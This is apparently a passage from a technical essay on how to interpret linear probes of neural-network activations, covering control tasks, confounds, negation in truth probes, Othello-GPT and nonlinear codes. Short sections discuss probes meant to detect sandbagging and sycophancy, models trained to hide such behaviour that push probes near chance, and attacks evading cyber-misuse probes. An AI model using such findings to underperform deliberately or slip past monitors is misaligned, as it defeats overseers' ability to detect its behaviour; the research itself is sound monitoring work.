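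Selectivity also compares two different kinds of task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The control task therefore only requires memorising each word's label, while the real task sometimes requires context.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison. Other tests in the same study pointed to the opposite conclusion. The explanation may be that a representation that identifies the word already contains what is needed to look up its random label, so good performance on the control task isn't due to the probe alone.

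The meaning of selectivity depends on what the control task randomises. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as giving random labels to inputs, and they take high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. But if each input gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out inputs better than chance. Selectivity is then just accuracy on the real task minus chance, which adds little to an ordinary shuffled-label test.

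*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other. The real probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected something besides position.

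As an alternative to selectivity, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The number is smaller if a probe can predict the labels accurately from few examples or with a simple rule. Transmitting labels that are easy to read from the input also takes few bits, so this measure still needs a baseline without the trained layers.

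### Identical questions with and without an instruction

Saglam and colleagues tested whether a short instruction separates a model's representations of otherwise identical prompts. They took questions from three benchmarks on common sense, school mathematics and academic subjects, and began each prompt with "Answer the following question." In a second version of each prompt, they added "Think step by step and show all your reasoning before giving the final answer." They ran the same separability test they had used for scientific topics on instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models, again using the activation at the last input token.

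Accuracy rose to 100% more sharply across the layers than it had for scientific topics. The smallest benchmark has 17,584 prompts, above Cover's threshold of 10,242 for the widest model, so the separation is not a result of too few examples. Saglam and colleagues call the separation striking because the prompts differ by only 15 tokens. They suggest that the instruction makes the answers more uniform, and so the clusters tighter.

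The text alone distinguishes the groups, since a rule that checks whether the prompt contains the instruction would sort every prompt correctly. Scientific abstracts on one topic share no such sentence, so the instruction should be easier to detect than a shared topic, even if it has no effect on how the model plans its answer.

Before the first layer, both versions of a question have the same embedding at the last token, which is the probed token, so no classifier can do better than 50%. Attention must have brought in some information from the instruction. But an untrained transformer might do this too. Random attention weights tend to spread attention over all the earlier tokens, so the last position would receive a mixture that includes the instruction's 15 tokens.

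Saglam and colleagues report no word-count, embedding-layer or random-weight baseline for this comparison. Without one, the result shows that information about the instruction reaches the last token, but not that the model represents a mode of reasoning.

Saglam and colleagues tested the role of vocabulary in the topic experiments by masking words that are rare in general English. Computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable after 10% of words were masked by frequency rank, but other pairs remained highly separable up to thresholds of 50–60%, so their separation doesn't depend only on rare technical terms. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that some words common in general English are still much more common in one field than another. Fitting a word-count classifier to the same masked text would measure how well these differences in word frequency distinguish the fields.

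A researcher could compare instructions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "Show your reasoning, then give the answer" and "Give the answer, then show your reasoning". Word counts and averaged embeddings are identical for the two versions of each question, so neither baseline can separate them. A random-weight transformer might still detect the order, and the trained model's advantage over it would measure what training contributed.

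## Does the boundary follow the category or something that varies with it?

A probe can use any property of the input that the model computes and that varies with the labels. If a researcher takes deductive questions from one exam and inductive questions from another, a probe that separates them may detect the type of reasoning, or only differences in the exams' subject, difficulty or style.

Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of confound, because a random split leaves the same link between category and confound in the training and held-out sets. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 5 for one format and −5 for the other, and the second is ½ for category A and −½ for category B. If every A example has the first format and every B example the second, the groups are at (5, ½) and (−5, −½). The support vector direction and the difference of means both point along (10, 1),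 and held-out accuracy is 100%. But an A example in the second format, at (−5, ½), has a score of −49.5, so the classifier assigns it to B. It makes the opposite error on B examples in the first format, so its accuracy on examples that reverse the link is 0%.

As noted earlier, a shuffled-label test can't reveal the confound either.

### Three types of reasoning from three benchmarks

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a confound of this kind in Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers and 5,120 coordinates per activation. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from observations) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). Logistic regression on the last input token's activation at layer 32 classified the questions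 by benchmark with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, which uses each fifth of the data once as the test set.

Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so every other difference between the benchmarks was also a difference between the types of reasoning. αNLI questions have two answer options, while the others have four. LogiQA questions come with a passage to reason about, and ARC questions are about science.

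To separate format from reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and fitted a new probe to what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the chance level of 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

This control can't support that conclusion, because each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, so the two labels group the examples identically. Predicting activations from the benchmark therefore amounts to predicting each group's mean, and subtracting that prediction gives all three groups nearly the same mean. If the means coincide exactly, the groups' convex hulls share a point, so no hyperplane can separate them. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B had represented the three types of reasoning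 perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work remove only the option count and response length.

Their other checks don't settle the question either. A probe that used only the number of options had an accuracy of 33.3%. They interpret this as partial separation, but it is chance for three benchmarks. The number of options should allow 66.7%, because it identifies every αNLI question and leaves a guess between two benchmarks for the rest. A probe also separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, although they have the same number of options, so the separation doesn't require a difference in that number. But these two benchmarks still differ in subject and vocabulary.

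Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They take this to mean that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, but with 750 questions, that rate is about five standard errors above chance. They measured closeness by the similarity of last-layer activations, which could miss differences in reasoning or pick up differences in subject. A steering experiment on at most 15 questions was too small to be conclusive.

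The study therefore shows that perfect cross-validated accuracy on three benchmarks is no evidence that the model represents three types of reasoning separately, though the model may still do so. A better test would compare types of question within one benchmark, as Sahoo and colleagues propose, or use questions of all three types written in the same format and about the same subjects.

### Removing the evidence from the text

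Researchers can test whether a probe relies on particular words by removing those words and measuring its accuracy again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, does this for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The text may reveal the behaviour if a system prompt asks for it or the model describes it in its written reasoning. Filtering out such tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

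The study also includes models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it in their output. On these models, the probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging it was 0.51, almost at chance, compared with 0.89.

These drops are strong evidence that the original scores depended on text that stated the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the models don't represent the behaviour itself. A model trained to underperform may do so through a different internal process from a model instructed to, and a probe fitted to one process may not detect the other. Fitting a new probe to the trained models' activations would help show whether they don't represent the behaviour or represent it differently. Filtering also leaves the probe with fewer tokens, so it would be useful to compare the results with those from removing the same number of tokens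 at random.

Filtering can also remove too little. Even if a probe ignores the activations at the system prompt's tokens, attention may already have copied the instruction into later activations that the probe does read. Researchers would have to run the model without the instruction to remove its influence completely, which could also remove the behaviour they are studying.

Saglam and colleagues' keyword masking, described in the previous section, changes the input before the model runs. The results come from the final layers of the largest Mistral model and Llama 3.1 8B. The test requires perfect separation, so a pair of topics fails if a single abstract is misclassified. Computer science and electrical engineering failed early, at a threshold of 10%, but this doesn't mean that accuracy fell to chance.

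Masking is harder to interpret for topics than for sandbagging. Technical words are part of what makes a text a physics abstract, and above 60% masking, the remaining text could come from any technical field. A drop in probe accuracy at that point shows that the topic has disappeared from the input, not that the earlier probe relied on a confound.

### How well a probe can do without the concept

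Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurately a probe can detect a visual concept when its training data contain no example of it. They used ResNet-50 and the 148 concepts described earlier, such as horse, building and car. For each concept, the procedure had four steps:

1. Fit an ordinary probe to 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on other images without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels as having it.
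3. Fit a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the concept.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the concept and 100 without it.

The ordinary probes had an average accuracy of 81%, and the probes trained on false positives reached 74%, where chance is 50%. Training on false positives therefore gave 24 of the ordinary probes' 31 percentage points above chance. For example, a probe trained without any horses can recognise many pictures of horses, perhaps from features such as grass or fences. An accuracy of 81% is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the named concept.

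The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for probes trained on the related concepts of sink and toilet. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that spurious correlations account for a significant part of the ordinary probe's accuracy. But their procedure produces some of this similarity by itself. The ordinary probe's false positives are images that score highly along its direction, so a second probe that separates them from other images will tend to point the same way. This would happen even if the ordinary probe's direction matched the concept exactly, so the cosine doesn't measure how much of that direction is spurious.

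They propose three further kinds of measure: hard accuracy, segmentation scores and augmentation robustness. Segmentation scores can be computed for images because their dataset marks which pixels belong to each object, so researchers can check whether a probe responds to a horse, for example, or to the field around it.

### Matched pairs and crossed designs

The most direct remedy is to break the link between the category and the suspected confound when constructing the data. Let c be 1 or −1 for the category and f be 1 or −1 for the format, and suppose that an activation is

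m + cu + fv + noise

where m is the overall mean and u and v are the vectors for category and format. If both categories and both formats are equally common, the difference between the category means is

2(u + ρv)

where ρ is the correlation between category and format. When each category has its own format, ρ is 1 and the difference of means gives equal weight to u and v. In a crossed design, every category appears equally often in every format, so ρ is 0 and the format cancels out. A crossed version of the reasoning experiment would include deductive, inductive and abductive questions in both two-option and four-option form. Researchers could then fit the probe to one form and test it on the other.

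Matched pairs hold everything except the category fixed within each pair. This controls for any property that both members share, such as length or topic, even if the researcher hasn't thought of it. However, the method of making the pairs can introduce a new difference.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, examined a case where matching didn't help. Earlier work had looked for a direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect programs by comparing each task's reference solution with a language model's failed attempt. The two programs had different authors and could differ in structure, variable names and style. Ribeiro and colleagues made closer pairs by adding one bug to a correct program, such as changing a + b to a − b. They used 20 types of edit and tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion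 parameters.

On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 programming tasks, a direction fitted to these pairs separated them with high accuracy but didn't carry over to the practical task of picking a correct program from four candidates. Artificial bugs may differ from the mistakes that language models make. A changed operator may look out of place in an otherwise good program, while a model can write consistent code that solves the wrong problem. Using matched pairs can therefore make a probe's result on those pairs cleaner but the pairs less representative of models' mistakes.

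### Truth and negation

Probes for truth illustrate why crossed designs matter, because researchers fitted several early ones only to statements without "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one of these probes, a small multilayer neural network rather than a linear classifier, for LLaMA 30B. They trained it on statements about six subjects and tested it on a seventh, with accuracy between 69% and 97%.

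They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent. In the columns marked "more data", the training set also included the original statements on the test subject and negated statements on the other subject in the table.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more data | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more data |
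|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50% before the researchers added more data. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18% on negated facts, because it would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. A probe that labelled all negated statements false would score about 50%. The actual scores lie between these two values.

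Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could coincide with truth in datasets of true and false statements, including "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" and "commonly believed". Testing on negated statements can rule out the first, but others are harder to exclude because researchers need statements whose labels are beyond dispute, and those tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify.

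They also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probe's two outputs must add up to 1, with one close to 0. Their probes met these conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probes had mostly learned to detect "not", which satisfies the conditions as well as detecting truth does. The researchers had standardised the two kinds of statement separately, but this didn't prevent the problem.

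Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They used six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements, and modelled each activation as

μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the mean for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative but lower if they are negated.

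In the simplest case, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1). After subtracting μ, true and false affirmative statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated statements are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A difference of means fitted only to affirmative statements points along (1, 1). It gives 2 to true affirmative statements and −2 to false ones, but 0 to all negated statements. The direction (1, 0) gives 1 to every true statement and −1 to every false one.

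More generally, a difference of means fitted to affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. The gap between true and false negated statements along this direction is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ||t_G||² − ||t_P||²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe sorts negated statements backwards. This is consistent with Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth directions for statements and their negations are opposite in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, where t_G is close to zero. A longer t_P may also explain the scores below 50% in LLaMA 30B, though those probes weren't linear.

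At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, separated along the general truth direction t_G with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues also fitted t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P to five topics and tested them on the sixth. The AUROC for t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as their model of the activations predicts. They found similar pairs of directions in other language models, including Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

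After Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the activations, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable. But the direction that separated them failed on other topics, so it must have depended on features that vary with truth only among statements about cities. A probe fitted to one topic can therefore score highly on held-out statements from that topic without finding t_G.

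Bürger and colleagues found no clear third direction when they added statements containing "and" or "or", or statements in German. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions, since other kinds of statements might require more. Their data also don't distinguish truth from common belief.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Testing on a second dataset can expose a confound that is absent or reversed there. Bürger and colleagues trained several classifiers on affirmative and negated statements from all but one topic, then tested them on the remaining topic. Logistic regression was 94.6% accurate, the difference of means was 92.2% accurate, and their own method, which uses the general truth direction t_G and a polarity direction, was 93.9% accurate. Including both kinds of statement in the training data therefore mattered more than the choice of classifier.

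The classifiers' accuracy differed more on a test less like their training data, in which Llama 3 8B played roles such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, their method was 94% accurate, the difference of means 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. Prompts with a reason to lie differ in their text from prompts without one. Classifiers trained on a random split of the role-play data could have learned that difference, but these were fitted only to simple factual statements. The sample is small, though, and the replies came from only 26 scenarios, each in two versions.

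Success on another dataset rules out only confounds that the two datasets don't share. For example, if both contain only uncontroversial statements, a probe for common belief will succeed on both. Failure may have causes other than a confound. The scores may have shifted relative to the threshold, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, or the probe's way of combining tokens may not suit the new inputs.

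*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports such a problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One baseline was a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, and this averaging can explain part of the problem. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and all others −1. If 40 of 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 1.4 and the probe detects the request. If 40 of 10,000 are harmful, the average is −0.98 and the probe misses it, even though its direction separates harmful tokens from the others as well as before.

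Kramár and colleagues improved results on long inputs with nonlinear probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Broad transfer also required more varied training data, and some attacks designed to evade detection still succeeded. Solving one problem may leave others, so researchers should report results separately for each kind of new input.

### A separation that survived strong controls

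When researchers train the model themselves, they can assign the category at random. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) did this in *Fresh in memory* to test whether activations encode the order in which a model learned facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in succession. Together, the datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with a random string in place of each name. Each person appeared in only one dataset.

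The researchers then gave the model new questions such as "What does [string] mean?" and fitted a probe to distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the last. The probe was more than 90% accurate on people it hadn't been trained on. The questions differed only in their random strings, so the probe couldn't have separated the groups by topic, wording or format.

The probe's accuracy was 50% in three control experiments, in which the researchers mixed all the datasets from the start of fine-tuning, used the model without fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels. The result without fine-tuning shows that the probe couldn't tell the groups apart from the strings alone. Together with the result for mixed data, it shows that the order of training caused the difference.

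The order of training could still affect a simpler property, such as the length of the activations or the model's confidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a model trained in two stages, using 13 statistics. Six described the activation, including its length and largest value, and seven described the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. For each set, they binned the examples by all its statistics at once and kept equal numbers from both stages in every bin. They compared probes trained on these balanced examples with probes trained on random subsets of the same size, because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself.

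Balancing lowered accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions. At most positions, measures of confidence over longer continuations explained a few percentage points. None of these properties accounts for the whole separation, and its cause is still unknown.

It is also unclear whether the probe detects training order itself. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets, that dataset's average activation moved to the most recent end of the direction, which suggests that the direction tracks recency. But training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average towards that end, so the direction partly reflects the amount of training. After 30 further passes over all the data in mixed order, every dataset was equally recent, yet a probe could still distinguish the first dataset from the last with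 about 63% accuracy.

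## What does it show when a linear classifier fails?

A low held-out score shows that one classifier, fitted in one way to one set of activations, did not recover the labels. The model may still encode the information, because a low score can have several other causes.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Add examples and see whether held-out accuracy keeps rising |
| A poor fit | Standardise the activations, vary the penalty and try another linear classifier |
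| The wrong layer or token position | Repeat the test at other layers and positions |
| Labels that don't match the model's own variables | Relabel the examples, or fit a separate classifier to each subset |
| A nonlinear code | Fit a nonlinear classifier to the same activations |
| Absent information | Rule out the other causes |

If the researcher projected the activations first, the projection may also have discarded the direction that separates the groups.

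### Too few examples, a poor fit or the wrong place

In the earlier example with noise in 4,096 coordinates, suppose the two groups' means are 2 units apart instead of 4. The best possible accuracy is then 84%, but a difference-of-means classifier fitted to 100 examples per group has an expected held-out accuracy of 59%, which is too close to chance to tell apart with a small test set. Expected accuracy rises to 72% with 1,000 examples per group and 82% with 10,000.

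Researchers can find out how large a difference their procedure would have detected by adding a vector of known length to a random half of the activations, then fitting a classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the classifier can't separate them even when the vector is long, its failure on the real labels is weak evidence that the groups don't differ.

The result can also depend on which linear classifier is used. Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, tested whether BERT separates phrasal verbs, such as "give up", from prepositional verbs, such as "look at". On the input layer's activations for the verb, logistic regression was 87% accurate and a linear support vector classifier was 63% accurate. Both methods choose from the same hyperplanes, so a more accurate hyperplane existed than the one the support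 vector classifier chose. The gap is about 275 of the 1,145 test examples. Two verbs could account for all of it, because the test set had only nine verbs and the input layer represents a verb almost identically every time it occurs.

Accuracy also depended on which representation was classified. The highest accuracy was 99% for the verb's own token but 85% for the average over all the tokens in the sentence.

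### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a linear probe that failed because of its labels comes from a model trained on games of Othello. In this board game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model received only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

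Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. The lowest error rate of a linear probe in any layer was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could use. A nonlinear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and 25.4% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

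Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same model by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", depending on whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. The table gives their accuracies at the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
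|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The black/white labels and the "mine"/"yours" labels are related by an XOR with whether the turn is odd or even. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on odd turns and −1 on even turns. Under Nanda and colleagues' rule, black discs are "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns, so a disc is black when m and t have the same sign. In (m, t) coordinates, black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the model represents m and t along separate directions, no linear combination of the two separates black from white.

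This would also explain why the linear probe for colour still scored about 75%. On average, about 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 76% of the time.

A researcher who suspected an XOR could fit separate linear probes to odd and even turns. On odd turns, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a probe for colour would succeed. The probe for even turns would also succeed, but with the opposite direction.

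Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a model that predicts legal moves only needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, even though black and white are the obvious labels to someone looking at a board. Some of Othello-GPT's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests that the model computes the board in these terms.

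Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on how the researcher defines the variable. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

Someone who tries enough labellings may find one that a linear classifier fits by chance. Chance can't explain the Othello result, because the new labels follow one simple rule and the probes were accurate on 1,000 held-out games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiments to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

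A linear classifier can also fail because the information is missing from the representation. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe for whether a square is empty was 76.8% accurate before the first attention step and 98.9% accurate after it. Before that step, the activation at each position contains only the latest move, so a probe can't decode the rest of the game from it.

Near the end of a game, the probes for "mine" and "yours" become less accurate, and the model often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may find legal moves late in the game without computing the full board. If so, part of the board may be missing from the activations even though the model plays legally.

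### Categories that no hyperplane can separate

Relabelling does not always help, because a model can represent a property by how far an activation is from some value, regardless of side. A small text classifier built for a 2026 AI safety puzzle detects eight properties of a text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food. In a hidden layer with 64 coordinates, linear probes detected seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.99. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the AUROC was 0.49 for a linear probe and 0.99 for an MLP.

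The network represents countries along the same direction as food. The sign of the activation's coordinate along this direction indicates whether the text mentions food, and a coordinate close to zero indicates that it mentions a country. Suppose the coordinate is 2 for food alone, ½ for food and a country, −½ for a country alone and −2 for neither. A threshold at 0 detects food, but no single threshold detects countries, because their coordinates lie between those of texts without a country. Squaring the coordinate gives 4 without a country and ¼ with one, so a threshold of 1 separates them. In the puzzle model, the squared coordinate alone detected countries with an AUROC of 0.98.

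The mean activation is the same with and without a country in this example, so a researcher who looked only at the difference of means would find nothing.

Circles are another nonlinear code. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts or parts that are never active together. The circle is nonlinear only in that one direction is not enough to represent it. It lies in a plane, so two linear readings locate any day.

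In that plane, a line can separate a set of days from the rest only if the days are consecutive. It can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. Of the 128 ways to divide the seven days into two labelled groups, 44 can be made with a line. The full activations may contain other differences between the days, so a classifier that isn't restricted to the plane could still succeed on the other 84.

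A classifier restricted to this plane could also miss the time of day. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early time shifts a day's representation towards the previous day, and a late time shifts it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]." They found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, not a continuous ring.

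A shift around a circle points in opposite directions on opposite sides, so no single direction in the plane separates early from late for all seven days. But 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside the plane, and most of that was along the first principal component. A linear classifier with access to that component could therefore detect a difference that one fitted only to the plane would miss.

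### Why a stronger probe does not settle the matter

If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds on held-out data, the activations contain information about the category, but it is less clear what this reveals about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that it reveals nothing about the model if the probe is powerful enough.

The argument begins by defining the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a category T and a representation R:

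I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the category, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average loss in bits on new data is at least H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the category. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate one they can find, however complex it is.

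The data processing inequality implies that activations can't contain more information about the category than the text does. If every sentence also produces different activations, as the study assumes for BERT, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so they contain exactly as much information about the category as the text does. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from any such model, and its score would depend on the language rather than the model.

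Even powerful probes are imperfect. The study trained 50 deep MLPs for each comparison, kept the one with the best validation score and measured how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained. For English, BERT's activations reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context, reduced it to 0.39.

In six of the eleven languages, however, the probe did at least as well with fastText as with BERT. For Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The study assumes that BERT's activations identify the word, so they must contain all the information in its fastText vector. It attributes the result to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. A nonlinear probe can therefore also fail to find information that is present.

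The usual reply to the argument is that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. The study accepts this as another interpretation of probing, and notes that simple probes may show whether later parts of a network can easily use the information. A single neuron in the next layer can detect a linearly separable category in one step. If only a deep network can recover the category, the model would need further layers to detect it.

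This reply justifies linear probes as tests of what is available to a single neuron, but it doesn't justify treating linear failure as proof that the model can't use a category. In the puzzle model, the next layer can use two neurons to compute the absolute value of the coordinate s as max(0, s) + max(0, −s), and the layer after that can apply a threshold. The complete network detects countries with over 95% accuracy, even though a linear probe on the hidden layer performs at chance.

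A nonlinear probe can also do part of the computation itself. In Othello-GPT, it could work out a disc's colour by combining its owner with whose turn it is, whether or not the model ever does so. But the same type of probe had an error rate of 25.4% on a network with random weights, so it could not reconstruct the board from an untrained mixture of the moves. Training must have made most of the board easier to decode, though the model may represent it as "mine" and "yours" and never as black and white.

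### Linear and nonlinear probes on 16 language models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes on 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. For a word in a sentence, the probes predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. The data contained 54,816 examples, with 8 types of inflection and 7,848 lemmas.

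For inflection, linear probes and MLPs both had accuracies between 0.9 and 1.0 in every layer, so the MLPs had no clear advantage. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored only 0.65 to 0.90. Nonlinear classifiers can therefore do worse than linear ones, and one that fails may be a poor match for the data.

Linear probes for lemmas had an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers, which declined with depth. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, it fell from 0.9 to 0.3. MLPs were more accurate overall, and their accuracy declined less. Li and Subramani call the difference between nonlinear and linear accuracy the linear separability gap, and conclude that later layers encode lemmas in an increasingly nonlinear way.

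Probe size doesn't explain the gap. With 64 hidden units, the MLP had about 760,000 weights for a model with 4,096 coordinates, compared with 32 million for the linear probe. But the probes also minimised different losses. The linear probe used squared error, which can fail to identify a class that lies between others. Suppose three equally common classes are at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. The squared-error fit gives the middle class a score of ⅓ everywhere, so at 0 it only ties with the other two, while a linear classifier trained with the MLP's loss can identify all three. Adding such a classifier to the comparison would show how much of the gap is due to a nonlinear code.

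Li and Subramani also ran control tasks, in which each word has a fixed random label. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lemmas with both kinds of probe, so the lemma probes may have mostly memorised each word's label. If so, the gap would indicate that a word's identity becomes harder to read linearly in later layers, not that the models represent lemmas as a separate category.

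### Separable groups need not form compact clusters

A weak score on a measure of clustering is different from the failure of a linear classifier. In addition to their classifiers, Kissane and colleagues used the generalised discrimination value (GDV). They standardised each coordinate, multiplied it by ½ and computed

GDV = (average distance within groups − average distance between groups) / √D

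where D is the number of coordinates. The value is 0 for groups that overlap completely, and −1 indicates very strong separation. For the verb tokens in BERT, the strongest value in any layer was −0.049.

Kissane and colleagues treat this as evidence of weak linear separability, and suggest that their classifiers succeeded because BERT encodes the distinction nonlinearly. But both classifiers were linear, so their 99% accuracy on test examples means that a single hyperplane puts nearly all of those examples on the correct side. Some of the accuracy may come from familiar words, since three of the nine test verbs share their main word with training verbs, as "take up" does with "take over". The result may therefore generalise less well to new verbs, but the boundary is still linear.

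GDV is weak here because it depends on distances over all the coordinates, while a classifier can ignore the coordinates that don't help. Suppose two groups have independent noise of equal variance in BERT's 768 coordinates, and their means are far enough apart for a linear classifier to reach 99% accuracy. If the difference is spread evenly over the coordinates, GDV is only about −0.005, because most of the distance between any two points is noise. BERT's GDV was about ten times as strong.

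A strong GDV doesn't guarantee linear separability either. If one group is at 0 on a line and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1, GDV is about −0.35, seven times as strong as the value for BERT's verbs, but no threshold separates the groups.

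## Does the model depend on the direction that separates the groups?

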